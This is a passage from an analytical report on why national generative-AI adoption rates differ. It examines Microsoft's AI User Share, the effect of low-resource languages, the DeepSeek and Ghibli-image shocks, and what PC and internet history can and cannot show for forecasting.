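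The United States is the opposite case. It is very rich and has a high exposure score, but it ranked only 21st in 2026. Microsoft attributes part of the shortfall to low use in rural counties. But use averaged 32.9% in metropolitan counties, compared with 31.3% nationally, and the United States would rise only to about 19th if the whole country matched the metropolitan rate. Misra and colleagues suggest public attitudes, education, regulation and employers' adoption of AI as other possible reasons, but they don't test any of them.

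Singapore and the UAE are far above the trend for different reasons. Singapore's jobs are well suited to AI use, with 74% of its workers in office and professional work and one of the highest exposure scores in the world. Its lead also appears in independent data. In April 2025, 80% of its internet users visited ChatGPT, by far the highest share in the World Bank's study. But its exposure score predicts an AI User Share only nine points above that of the United States, and the actual gap in early 2026 was 32 points.

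The UAE has a lower exposure score than the United States, which would put its AI User Share nine points below the American share, but it was 39 points above. The UAE is also absent from the World Bank's top five for ChatGPT use. Its exposure score is lower because many of its workers have manual jobs, and Microsoft's method assumes that people without a Windows computer use AI about as much as computer owners do. If many workers in the UAE have only a phone and use AI less than office staff, the 73.3% share is too high. The UAE probably has very high use, but its lead over other countries is less certain than the ranking suggests.

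Government policy is the usual explanation for why the UAE and Singapore lead the ranking. The UAE appointed a minister for artificial intelligence in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and later founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which also trains people already in work, including leaders of industrial companies. Singapore published national AI strategies in 2019 and 2023. Both governments started early and kept going, but many others have published AI strategies without similar results.

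The UAE's lead over Singapore has also grown, from less than a point in the first half of 2025 to nine points a year later. Jassem (2026) reported the widening lead in September in *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption*. Both countries have long supported AI, so that support cannot explain why adoption suddenly grew so much faster in one than in the other. A newer policy in the UAE might explain it, or a change in the phone and device data behind the estimate.

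Microsoft also names new national policies among the reasons for Japan's rapid growth in early 2026, alongside better Japanese-language models and a wider choice of AI products. It does not estimate their separate effects, and all three arrived at about the same time. Henseke's finding on workplace training is the best evidence that something a government could influence affects AI use, but it is only a correlation across 35 countries. A government could learn more by allocating training places by lottery and comparing AI use a year later between applicants who got a place and those who did not.

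## Do countries adopt faster when models handle their language well?

Language may explain part of the difference in AI use between countries that remains after allowing for income and internet access. A telephone works as well in Quechua as in Danish, but a language model learns from text, so its skill in a language depends largely on how much text in that language is available online.

Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* that nearly half of web content is in English, the first language of only 5.1% of people. Other major languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, have roughly a tenth as much, and most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have almost none.

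The number of people who speak a language only weakly predicts how much work developers put into it. Occhini and colleagues, who used Gompertz curves to track how many speakers the models cover, also counted the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explains only 30% of the variation in the number of models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. These counts don't measure how well models handle a language, and a large chatbot may work adequately in Igbo even if few developers have built a model for it.

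A student in Malawi who asks a chatbot a question in Chichewa and gets a garbled answer may give up or ask again in English. National usage figures can show the effect of people giving up, and chat logs can show people switching to English.

### Comparing countries by language

The language study uses the AI User Share, a measure Misra also led the work on, for 147 economies. The researchers sorted languages into three groups by how much text FineWeb2, a collection of web pages in more than 1,000 languages, contains in each. The high-resource group includes English, Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese, and the mid-resource group includes Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Thai. Languages outside these two groups count as low-resource. The researchers took each country's languages from the CIA World Factbook and had GPT-5 pick the dominant one, which determined the country's group.

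In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in the countries labelled low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Much of that gap reflects poverty, so Misra and colleagues controlled for GDP per head, access to electricity and the internet, and population age structure.

They also gave more weight to the countries that most resemble the low-resource ones. From the same four characteristics, they estimated the probability e that a country is low-resource. Each low-resource country has a weight of 1, and every other country has this weight:

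weight = e ÷ (1 − e)

A rich country with an e of 0.05 gets a weight of about 0.05, while a poor country with an e of 0.8 gets a weight of 4. The researchers then fitted a fractional logit, a type of regression whose predictions stay between 0% and 100%. The result estimates how much higher AI use would be in the low-resource countries if their dominant language were not low-resource.

Without the estimated language effect, use in these countries would be 2.1 percentage points higher, rising from 10.0% to 12.1%. That is an increase of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 38%. Misra and colleagues describe this as use about 20% lower, but that figure is relative to the countries' actual use. The shortfall is 17% relative to the 12.1% they would otherwise reach. The estimated language effect is less than a fifth of the 11.4-point raw gap between the two groups.

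The researchers repeated the analysis with three other methods.

| Method | Effect on AI User Share, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted fractional logit (main estimate) | −2.07 | −3.76 to −0.38 |
| Weighting alone | −2.32 | −3.89 to −0.75 |
| Weighting combined with a regression | −1.69 | −3.48 to 0.09 |
| Ordinary regression | −1.88 | −3.77 to 0.01 |

All four estimates are close to two points, which is reassuring, but they come from the same countries and labels. Two of the intervals barely include zero.

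The main weakness is that the comparison group is worth only about 21 equally weighted countries, because the weights heavily favour a few countries. For example, five countries with weights of 8, 1, 1, 1 and 1 provide about as much information as two equally weighted countries, since the square of the total weight (144) divided by the sum of the squared weights (68) is 2.1. The countries with the largest weights are probably poor ones with a high-resource label, because few rich countries resemble the low-resource group.

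### How reliable are the labels?

Many poor countries are labeled high-resource because of a colonial language. Angola counts as high-resource because of Portuguese, and Nigeria because of English, although tens of millions of Nigerians grow up speaking Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo. Mozambique counts as low-resource, although its official language is also Portuguese. That difference may be justified, since Portuguese is much more common in Angolan homes, but others are harder to defend. French has long been the main language of government in both Benin and Côte d'Ivoire, yet the study labels Benin high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire low-resource.

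The labels also don't account for second languages. The Philippines counts as low-resource, although English is a main language in its schools and many Filipinos could easily use a chatbot in English. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this and say reliable figures on second languages are often missing.

Random labelling errors would make the estimated effect too small. If a fifth of the countries in each group belonged in the other, the measured gap would be 60% of the true one, so a measured gap of 2.1 points would imply a true gap of 3.5. Misra and colleagues report that other labelling rules gave similar or larger effects, but they don't give the figures.

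Microsoft gives about a quarter of the 147 economies regional figures, which also affects the result. Nigeria, Mali and Niger share one figure, so comparing them can't reveal any effect of language, even though the study labels Nigeria and Mali high-resource and Niger low-resource. Ethiopia, Eritrea and Burundi, all low-resource, share another, so the study counts a single estimate as three countries with low use.

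Other omissions could make the estimate too large. The controls don't include literacy, digital skills or the share of office jobs, and that share helps predict AI use even after allowing for income. If countries with low-resource languages have a smaller share of office jobs than other equally rich countries, the regression will attribute part of the resulting difference in AI use to language. Having a low-resource language probably does reduce use, but the data can't show whether the true effect is one point or four.

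### Did the gap change between 2024 and 2025?

Between 2024 and 2025, use grew by 17% in the low-resource countries and by 23% in the others. With the same controls and weights, the estimated language gap was 1.2 points in 2024 and 2.1 points in 2025. The interval for 2024 runs from a 4% disadvantage for the other countries to a 33% disadvantage for the low-resource countries, so there may have been no gap that year.

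Misra and colleagues then tested the change directly with a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how much each group changed. They estimated a change of 0.08 points in the gap, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00, so the gap could have closed completely or doubled. They conclude that low-resource countries are not catching up, but a year of data this imprecise can't rule out that they are.

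### What early users did

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) compared the share of users of Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot who wrote mostly in English with the estimated share of the population who know English. The study analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with the chatbot between April and September 2024. It sampled up to 250 users from each of 227 countries and territories, kept only people with at least five conversations, and used software to identify the language of each conversation.

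In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was smaller than the share of the population that speaks it. Many people there who could have used English evidently preferred their own language. In Asia, Oceania and Africa, English was more common among users than in the population.

This pattern matches how well the models handle each language. Daepp and Slaughter averaged the scores of 15 models on MMLU-ProX, a test with the same questions in many languages. The average was 64.6 for the 12 languages from Europe and the Americas, 58.1 for the 12 from Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 for the five from Africa. Arabic and most other languages with averages below about 65 appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. Above 65, use rose with the score. African languages were almost absent.

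The users' education may explain part of the result. Early users in a poor country are probably better educated than their neighbours and more likely to know English, so English would be over-represented even if the models handled every language perfectly. Schoolwork was the most common purpose in two-thirds of countries, and it was more common in poorer ones. Many secondary schools and universities in Africa and South Asia teach in English, so their students would ask for help with essays in English even if a model's Yoruba were excellent. Neither explanation accounts for the Europeans who know English and still write in their own language.

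The sampling method also favours languages spoken in many countries. With a limit of 250 users per country, the sample could include up to 5,000 Spanish speakers from twenty countries, but little more than 250 Hindi speakers, because most of them live in India. Languages such as Spanish, French and Portuguese also tend to score well, so part of the link between scores and use comes from the sampling method. Arabic is an exception, because people speak it in about twenty countries but rarely used it with Copilot.

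The study excludes anyone with fewer than five conversations, so it mostly misses people who tried a chatbot in their own language, got a poor answer and left. It therefore shows how language affects the way people use AI, but not how many people poor language support keeps away.

The finding still matters for forecasts because it suggests the language effect could grow as adoption rises. Suppose a quarter of a country's people know English well and the rest speak only a low-resource language. If 80% of the English speakers and 10% of the others eventually use AI, adoption will level off at 27.5%. While use is still at 10%, most users know English, and the country may look much like others with the same income. Once most English speakers have joined, growth slows sharply. Misra and colleagues measured the language gap when use in low-resource countries was only 10%, so the two-point gap they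 found may be a poor guide to the gap once adoption levels off.

### The Korean exam scores

South Korea is Microsoft's main example of people using AI more because models got better at their language. According to Microsoft, GPT-3.5 scored 16 on the Korean college entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored a perfect 100. Microsoft puts GPT-3.5's score below the 5th percentile, although the model was at about the 70th percentile on English-language exams. GPT-5 was above the 95th percentile in both languages. Past exam papers are public, so newer models may have seen some of the questions in training, but an improvement this large almost certainly reflects much better Korean.

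Microsoft acknowledges that South Korea was not a low-resource country to begin with, and Misra and colleagues label it mid-resource. Their three groups can't reflect the models' improvement from 16 to 100, because the label depends on how much Korean text is online, not on how well models handle it.

The timing of the improvement in Korean fits adoption less well. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and gave free users limited access then, but Microsoft dates the turning point to April 2025, when it says OpenAI released the model to all users. In spring 2025, free users gained GPT-4o's image generator, which set off a viral trend in South Korea. If better Korean had been enough to drive adoption, use should have started rising quickly in 2024. By Microsoft's figures, only about 17% of working-age South Koreans used AI in October 2024, compared with 23% of Americans.

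Microsoft links South Korea's gain of about five points in AI User Share in the second half of 2025 to GPT-5, which came out that August. But the share had risen faster before then, by about 1.1 points a month between October 2024 and June 2025, compared with 0.8 points a month in the second half of 2025. Its largest gain, 6.4 points in three months, came in early 2026, after GPT-5 had reached full marks. People may have taken months to hear that the models had improved, but if that delay can be any length, the explanation could fit almost any pattern of growth.

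National policy changed during the same half-year. In September 2025, the government turned its AI coordinating body into a National AI Strategy Committee that brings ministries together, and later announced plans for more AI-focused science high schools. Microsoft lists policy, language and the image trend as causes but does not estimate how much each contributed.

### Growth across Asia in 2026

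Twelve of the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are in Asia. South Korea led with 43%, followed by Thailand with 36%, Japan with 34% and Mongolia with 32%. Microsoft says one of the key drivers was stronger support for local languages, together with tools that also handle images and sound. It also credits smartphones and strong demand. According to the South Korean news site Digital Today, Microsoft's list of factors also includes investment in digital infrastructure and national AI strategies.

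Microsoft's evidence on language is rising scores on MMMLU, a test of general knowledge in 14 languages other than English. Of the 12 fast-growing Asian economies, only Japan and South Korea have a main language on the test. It omits Thai, Mongolian, Persian, Lao, Turkish, Vietnamese and Khmer. It includes Hindi, Bengali and Indonesian, but India, Bangladesh and Indonesia are not among the 15 fastest-growing economies. Models that improve in 14 languages probably improve in others too, but the test can't show whether they improved most in the languages spoken where use grew fastest.

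Growth was also fast in countries with very different language labels from Misra and colleagues, including Japan (high-resource), Thailand and Vietnam (mid-resource), and Mongolia, Uzbekistan and Cambodia (low-resource). Another cause is plausible in Iran, Russia and Belarus. Microsoft names them among the countries where people have most readily taken up DeepSeek, partly because it is free to use and American services are restricted there.

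The same gain in percentage points also produces a higher growth rate in a country that starts from a low level. Thailand's AI User Share reached 12.4% in the first quarter of 2026 and 13.4% in the second, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Its 36% growth up to the first quarter was a gain of about 3.3 percentage points, while the United States gained 5 points over the same period. A low starting point does not fully explain Thailand's growth rate, though, because use in the Global South as a whole grew by only 18%.

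Japan has the most detailed test scores. On MMLU, the English test from which MMMLU was developed, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 70% in English and 50% in Japanese, and GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. On a harder version, GPT-5 scored 85% in English and 87% in Japanese, so in principle a Japanese speaker lost little by using it in Japanese.

If models' better Korean and Japanese drove adoption, South Korea and Japan should have pulled further ahead of an English-speaking country after GPT-5. The table adds Japan to the earlier comparison of log-odds with the United States and extends it back to October 2024, again with a ceiling of 100%. The mid-2026 figures come from Nam for South Korea and 凤凰网 for Japan and the United States.

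| Interval between readings | South Korea's rise ÷ US rise | Japan's rise ÷ US rise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to first half of 2025 | 2.7 | not available |
| First half to second half of 2025 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Second half of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| First to second quarter of 2026 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

South Korea's lead over the United States in adoption growth was largest before GPT-5 and has shrunk since. Adoption in Japan grew about one and a half times as fast as in the United States throughout, with no clear change after the release. Microsoft describes Japanese adoption as accelerating in early 2026, but US adoption accelerated by a similar proportion at the same time. Better language support may still help explain why adoption grew faster in South Korea and Japan than in the United States, but the timing does not connect that growth to GPT-5.

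### How to separate language from other causes

The most useful test would be a model release that improves some languages and not others. Daepp and Slaughter suggest using the launch of improved models as a natural experiment, an event that affects some groups and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a new model scores 20 points higher than the old one in Thai and Turkish, but no higher in Polish or Vietnamese. People in all four countries can use it on the same day at the same price, and news of it reaches all of them. If use then speeds up in Thailand and Turkey but not in Poland and Vietnam, the model's improvement in Thai and Turkish is the likely reason, provided use was growing at similar rates in all four countries before the launch.

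Publicity could still confuse the result, since a company may advertise more where its model has improved. Repeating the test over several releases would help, because national policies and advertising campaigns are unlikely to coincide with language improvements every time. Quarterly figures would be too coarse, so the researchers would need monthly ones for each country.

Languages spoken in many countries offer a better test than Korean or Japanese. A new South Korean policy and an improvement in models' Korean affect the same population, so their effects are almost impossible to tell apart. If models get better at Arabic, use should rise in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco together, while a new policy in Jordan should raise it only there. Existing figures suggest that adoption can differ widely between countries that share a language. Jordan's share is about twice Egypt's, although people in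 both countries write the same standard Arabic.

Comparing regions within one country would hold national policy constant. Indian states, for example, differ in their main languages but get new models on the same day. If a release improves a model's Tamil much more than its Hindi, use should rise faster in Tamil Nadu than in Uttar Pradesh. Researchers could also check chat logs to see whether the new users in Tamil Nadu write in Tamil. If most of them write in English, the better Tamil probably didn't attract them.

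A company could also run a controlled experiment, giving a random half of new Swahili-speaking users a model with better Swahili and counting how many in each half are still active three months later. Income, policy and publicity would be the same on average in both halves, so any difference would come from the model. The experiment would measure whether better Swahili keeps users, but not whether it attracts people who have never tried a chatbot. Before running it on a large scale, the company would need to check the model's safeguards in Swahili, since safeguards can work less well in some languages.

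## Do viral moments bring lasting users?

Some of the fastest growth in AI use follows a shock, a single event such as a popular app launch or a social media craze that pushes adoption off its previous path. A forecaster who fits a curve to the months around a shock needs to know how many of the new users stay. Two well-known shocks in generative AI were the release of DeepSeek in January 2025 and a craze for cartoon-style pictures in South Korea that April.

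### DeepSeek in China and beyond

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offered a chatbot that competed with the best American ones and was free on the web and on phones. It also published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, under a licence that lets anyone download and adapt them. Within days the app overtook ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's US App Store.

Misra and colleagues tracked the three-month rolling average of the AI User Share in China and the United States. China's share rose from 8% to 20%, making it the world's largest AI market, while the American share stayed at around 25%. An app that topped the American download chart therefore made no visible difference to how many Americans used AI, probably because most people who tried it already used another chatbot. In China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, a good free chatbot could reach many people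 who had never used one.

DeepSeek also did well in countries under sanctions or with little access to American services. Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, helped by free access and promotion through partners such as the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Few people took up DeepSeek in South Korea or Israel, where other products already met local needs.

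A high market share does not show that DeepSeek created new users, since some may have switched from another chatbot. Microsoft's national readings can't separate the two groups, because the first reading mostly covers months after the release. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the AI User Share grew by 18% worldwide. Among the four sanctioned countries, growth was clearly faster in Iran (31%), Belarus (28%) and Russia (25%), but not in Cuba (18%). The evidence for Russia and Iran is weak, because Microsoft receives few usage records from either. In Africa, despite DeepSeek's popularity there, growth was only slightly faster than worldwide in South Africa (20%) and Egypt (18%), and slower in Kenya and Zambia (both 12%).

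Publishing the weights may have a slower effect, as other companies build products on them, and DeepSeek cannot withdraw the copies they have downloaded. Microsoft found that open-weight models produced 75% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, up from about a third at the end of 2025 (조, 2026, *MS "韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승"*). This share is weak evidence of how many people use these models, because it measures developers' traffic and a few automated programs can generate a great deal of text.

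### Ghibli-style pictures in South Korea

In spring 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a much better image generator, and people used it to redraw their photographs in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. The pictures filled South Korean social media, and a Korea Times headline on 1 April reported a daily record for ChatGPT use in the country. According to Microsoft, the craze brought millions of people to AI for the first time. South Korea later became the second-largest market for paid ChatGPT subscriptions, behind the United States, and OpenAI opened an office in Seoul.

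AI-generated pictures spread more easily than most of what people do with a chatbot. When someone posts a picture of her children as cartoon characters, her followers see it and many will ask how she made it, whereas her colleagues usually don't notice when she drafts an email with AI. Making such a picture also takes no technical skill.

### Three ways a shock can change the curve

A shock can make people adopt AI earlier than they would have, raise the rate at which users influence others, or raise the ceiling on adoption. The table shows the percentage of people using AI without a shock and after each kind, for a country where 20% of people use AI and adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 60% and a speed b of 0.8 a year.

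| Time since the shock | No shock | Adoption brought forward | Stronger influence (b = 1.0) | Higher ceiling (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 months | 22.7% | 24.0% | 23.5% | 23.1% |
| 6 months | 25.6% | 25.6% | 27.1% | 26.6% |
| 1 year | 31.6% | 31.6% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| 2 years | 42.7% | 42.7% | 47.2% | 49.8% |
| 5 years | 57.9% | 57.9% | 59.2% | 75.8% |

In the brought-forward case, everyone who would have started using generative AI in the next four months or so starts on the same day. Use jumps by four percentage points, stays flat for those months, and then continues along its old path.

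This assumes that the early joiners don't recruit anyone. If adoption spreads by word of mouth, they also tell their friends sooner, and the whole adoption curve shifts about four months earlier. Adoption would then be 4.2 points above its old path after one year and half a point above it after five, with the same ceiling.

A shock strengthens existing users' influence on others if it makes AI more visible or more interesting to talk about, as shared pictures do. Each user then brings in new ones faster, but the same people eventually adopt. A shock raises the ceiling on adoption if it makes AI useful or available to people who would otherwise never have used it. DeepSeek may have done this where American services are restricted, and an image generator might do it for people with little interest in text.

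A forecaster who knows the path adoption was on before a shock can tell from six months of data whether the shock merely brought adoption forward. Telling stronger influence from a higher ceiling takes much longer, because the two curves are half a point apart after a year and 2.6 points apart after two, while Microsoft's readings can stray from a smooth curve by more than a point. Surveys of new users could give an earlier answer. A higher ceiling should bring in people from groups that had barely used AI, such as older manual workers, while stronger influence should mostly bring in more of the kinds of people who were already joining.

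Some newcomers make one picture and never return. The AI User Share counts active users, so it would rise during the craze and then fall. If the craze instead leads people to adopt AI sooner than they otherwise would have, the share would rise and then level off. A real shock probably combines these effects.

### Did the users stay?

Misra and colleagues write that China's growth "appears to be sustained", which they take as a sign that DeepSeek is keeping its users. Their paper came out in early November 2025, so its data can cover little more than nine months of those users' activity. If the chart ends in June 2025, the date on the paper's regional figures, it covers about five months.

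A three-month rolling average also hides the drop after a surge. Suppose the true monthly share is 8% in January, 24% in February, 20% in March and 16% from April onwards. A researcher who stopped in April would see the average still rising to its peak of 20%, although the true share had fallen by a third since February. The average would not reach 16% until June.

China's later figures look more like that example than like steady use at 20%. Microsoft's figures for the country are 15.4% for the first half of 2025, 16.3% for the second half and 16.4% for the first quarter of 2026. The last gain, 0.1 points, was the smallest of any economy in its table. Data from before the release may have lowered the first figure, but it can't explain the later ones. Even if Microsoft kept averaging over all its data since late 2024, steady use at 20% would have raised the figure above 17% by the end of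 2025.

Some of the missing users may have switched to another chatbot. Microsoft's data are incomplete for China and leave out Doubao, so a student who moved from DeepSeek to Doubao would look like someone who had stopped using AI.

Even at 16.4%, China's share is about twice its level before DeepSeek, though some of that growth would have happened anyway. The world's share grew by nearly half between October 2024 and early 2026, and the same growth would have taken China from 8% to about 12%. On this rough comparison, between four and five points of the 12-point surge lasted. The true number could be well above or below that, because the estimate combines a rolling average with national readings, which Microsoft may calculate differently.

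Microsoft says that in South Korea, "engagement data suggests many continued exploring" other uses of AI after the craze faded. It doesn't say how many people did so, what counted as exploring or how long it followed them.

National figures can't show whether people who join during a viral moment stay, because they count users without following individuals. Suppose 26 of every 100 people use AI in one half-year, including five who came to make pictures, and 31 use it in the next. The share would rise by the same amount if all five stayed and five more people joined, or if all five left and ten others joined.

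The length of South Korea's growth is better evidence. 조 reported that the country had the largest rise among major economies for three quarters in a row up to June 2026, more than a year after the craze. If the craze had mostly led people to start using AI sooner than they otherwise would have, growth should have slowed sharply in the second half of 2025. It didn't, so either the newcomers stayed and recruited others, or something else brought in enough people to offset the loss.

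OpenAI could answer the question directly by comparing Korean accounts opened in February 2025 with those opened in the first week of April. If, say, 50% of the February accounts and 30% of the April accounts were still active a year later, the craze would have brought in less committed users, though perhaps many more of them. OpenAI's published study of how use changes after people sign up doesn't help, because its sample starts with accounts created in October 2025.

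### Three causes in one country

The three causes that Microsoft names for South Korea's rise should each leave different traces.

| Possible cause | When it arrived | What should follow if it mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Image craze | April 2025 | A burst of new users that spring, mostly making pictures, and similar bursts wherever the craze spread |
| Better Korean | GPT-4o by April 2025, GPT-5 in August | More text conversations in Korean, including among Korean speakers abroad |
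| Government policy | Mostly from September 2025 | Growth first in schools, workplaces and public services, and none among Koreans abroad |

Timing can separate the effect of policy from that of the craze for Ghibli-style pictures, but it can't easily separate the craze from the effect of GPT-4o's improved Korean. According to Microsoft, the model brought both the pictures and the improved Korean to all users in April 2025. Someone who came to make a cartoon and stayed to draft emails needed both, so dividing the credit between them may not make sense in that case.

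The policies are hard to date. Microsoft places the AI Basic Act, South Korea's main AI law, among the events of July to November 2025, but the National Assembly passed it in December 2024 and it took effect in January 2026. An analyst could therefore link the law to growth before the craze, just after it, or in early 2026, when the country had its largest quarterly gain.

Companies also release new products so often that almost any rise follows one closely. Microsoft's chart of AI use in Japan marks five OpenAI launches. Three of them (GPT-4.5, the image generator and the reasoning model o3) came within about seven weeks in spring 2025, so a three-month average can't separate their effects.

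Microsoft's explanation has also changed. In January 2026 it named the craze as one cause of the growth. In May it listed factors behind growth across Asia, with South Korea as the leading example. According to Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Records 37.1% AI Usage Rate...Fastest Growth Worldwide*, the list included infrastructure, strategy, language, consumer acceptance and a readiness to build new technology into daily life, but no viral trend. The two explanations are compatible, since the May list covers a later period and a whole region.

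In the first half of 2025, eight other economies had an AI User Share within half a point of South Korea's: Taiwan, the United States, Poland, Italy, the Czech Republic, Finland, Bulgaria and Jordan. By the first quarter of 2026, their shares had risen by 3.9 to 5.4 points, or 4.5 on average. South Korea's had risen by 11.2 points, so something specific to the country added nearly seven.

The craze can't have added those points directly, because the starting figure already includes April 2025. It could have contributed only through lasting effects, such as new users recruiting friends. Its direct effect would fall between October 2024 and the first half of 2025, when South Korea gained about five points more than the United States. If South Korea would otherwise have grown as fast as the United States, the craze directly added at most about five points. Some of that gain may also have come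 in the several months before the craze began.

### A weighted comparison group

A better comparison would choose and weight the other countries so that together they followed South Korea's path before the craze. Economists call the result a synthetic control. The estimated effect in any month t is:

effect(t) = South Korea's share − (w₁ × share of country 1 + w₂ × share of country 2 + …)

The weights w are zero or more and add up to 1. Researchers choose them using only data from before the shock, so that the weighted average matches the affected country's past AI use, income, internet access and share of office jobs.

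Suppose a craze hits a country in March, after the country's share rose from 17% in October to 19% in February. Over the same months, country A went from 15% to 17% and country B from 20% to 22%. Weighting A by 0.6 and B by 0.4 gives 17% and 19%, which matches the affected country exactly. By June, A is at 19% and B at 24%, so their weighted average is 21%. If the affected country is at 26%, the estimated effect of the craze is five percentage points.

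How that gap changes over time would show what kind of shock it was. If the craze only made people adopt sooner, the gap should close within months. If it strengthened influence between users, the gap should widen for a few years and then narrow as every country nears its adoption ceiling. If it raised the ceiling, the gap should keep widening and never close.

Researchers can check the result by pretending that each comparison country had the craze and repeating the calculation. If Taiwan or Poland also shows a five-point gap, the gap in the affected country could easily be chance. Researchers can also pretend that the craze came three months earlier, since a gap that opens before the real date can't be due to the craze.

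The method would be hard to apply to South Korea because a Korean series like the one Microsoft has published for Japan would have only four points up to March 2025. With twenty comparison countries, many sets of weights would match those four points by chance. Using a short list of similar countries would help, and monthly data going back to 2023 would help more.

The comparison countries also received the image generator, and Ghibli-style pictures were popular in many of them. The gap would therefore measure how much more strongly South Korea responded than the comparison countries did, and would exclude any growth the craze caused everywhere.

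Comparing South Korea with even a well-matched group would measure only the combined effect of everything particular to the country, so separating the three causes takes further comparisons. Korean speakers in Los Angeles or Tokyo use the same models and see many of the same pictures, but South Korean school policy doesn't affect them. If their use rose as fast as use in Seoul, policy probably mattered little. Data on rival chatbots such as Gemini would also help, because a government programme that teaches people to use AI should raise use of all chatbots, while a craze for ChatGPT's image generator should mostly raise use of ChatGPT. Chat logs could show whether people who joined in April 2025 were writing in Korean by the summer or had only made pictures.

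## How far ahead can national adoption be forecast?

Forecasters with little data on a new technology often use the longer history of an older one. For generative AI, they usually choose the personal computer or the internet, because surveys tracked both for decades. Those histories suggest that growth in American use of generative AI should soon slow sharply, but the latest data show no sign of this. Forecasts that extend the recent trend have worked well for a year ahead. Longer-range forecasts depend mostly on the maximum level of adoption the forecaster assumes.

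### Borrowing from the computer and the internet

In 1984 the US government began asking workers whether they used a computer for their job. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, adapted the question to generative AI and put it to about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in each survey round. They first gave respondents a definition and a few examples, such as ChatGPT. In 2024 a quarter of respondents said they had never heard of generative AI, and the researchers counted them as non-users without asking anything further.

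In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.6% of respondents used generative AI. Personal computers were at 20% three years after IBM released its PC in 1981, and the internet was at 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. AI's lead over the computer came from use outside work, where 34% used AI compared with 5% for the computer. Use at work was about level, with 27% of workers using AI in 2024 and 25% using a computer in 1984. Bick and colleagues think cost is a likely reason for the difference, since computers were expensive and chatbots are free to try.

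The survey has continued every quarter, and in May 2026 it put generative AI use among working-age Americans at 61.8%, up from 51.9% a year earlier, according to the economists' data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. That is almost twice Microsoft's figure of 33.0%. The survey counts AI built into other software, which Microsoft leaves out, and it relies on people's own reports of their use. The length of the reporting period can't explain the gap. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90% of American users say they use the tools every week, so weekly users alone would make up more than half of adults.

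Bengio and colleagues also report that AI has spread faster than the personal computer, but how much faster depends on the launch date chosen for the computer. Adoption among American workers took three years to reach 25% counting from 1981, the date Bick and colleagues use, but seven years counting from 1977, when the Apple II and two other popular computers went on sale. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier date would make computer adoption look slower. They chose 1981 because the IBM PC was the first computer to sell over a million units, and they say they based their launch dates partly on ChatGPT's answers.

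An earlier start date for generative AI has the opposite effect. OpenAI opened GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, to selected developers in June 2020. Measured from then, AI use at work had grown by about 6 percentage points a year by late 2024, more slowly than the 8 points a year for computers after 1981. Measured from ChatGPT's release, it had grown by about 13 points a year. GPT-3 was hardly a mass-market product, so 2022 is the better choice, but the choice of date determines whether AI or the computer spread faster at work. The October 2025 revision of the economists' paper says AI adoption at work was "as fast as" the computer's, while the version published in *Management Science* in 2026 says it was faster, although both abstracts give the same usage figures. Both also put overall use in late 2024 at 45% instead of the earlier estimate of 40%, a difference of about half a year's growth.

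A forecaster can avoid relying on launch dates by comparing how fast each technology grew once it was common. Internet use in the United States rose from 20% to 60% in five years, or 8 points a year. Computer use rose from 20% to 70% in 19 years, or under 3 points a year. Generative AI use gained 9.9 points in the year to May 2026, so its recent pace is close to the internet's during its fastest growth.

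After reaching 60%, though, the internet took about two more decades to reach 90%. If AI slowed in the same way, American use would be about 68% in mid-2030, whereas at its current pace it would reach 100% before then. The internet is a doubtful guide because people who were still offline in 2002 often needed to buy a computer and a subscription. Most Americans who don't use AI already own everything they need to use it, and their reasons for not using it may be easier or harder to overcome than the cost of getting online.

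### How long older technologies took to reach other countries

A forecaster can't learn much about technology adoption in Zambia or Thailand from American history. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay was shorter for newer technologies, falling from more than a century for steamships to under twenty years for personal computers.

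Comin and Martí Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), separated the time a technology takes to reach a country from how intensively people there use it once it arrives. Over two centuries, poor countries closed much of the gap in arrival times, but the gap in intensity widened. Their definition of intensity includes both how many people have the technology and how much each person uses it, so a country whose user share levelled off early would count as low-intensity.

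Generative AI reached most countries at almost the same time, because anyone there with an internet connection could open ChatGPT within days of its release. If it follows the pattern of earlier technologies, the lasting difference between rich and poor countries will be in the maximum level of adoption and in use per person. Microsoft's figures for the Global North and South are consistent with this, but they fit a difference in adoption speed equally well. The history of earlier technologies is a reason to doubt the common forecasting assumption that a poor country will reach a rich country's present level after a fixed number of years.

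### Does counting users overstate the speed?

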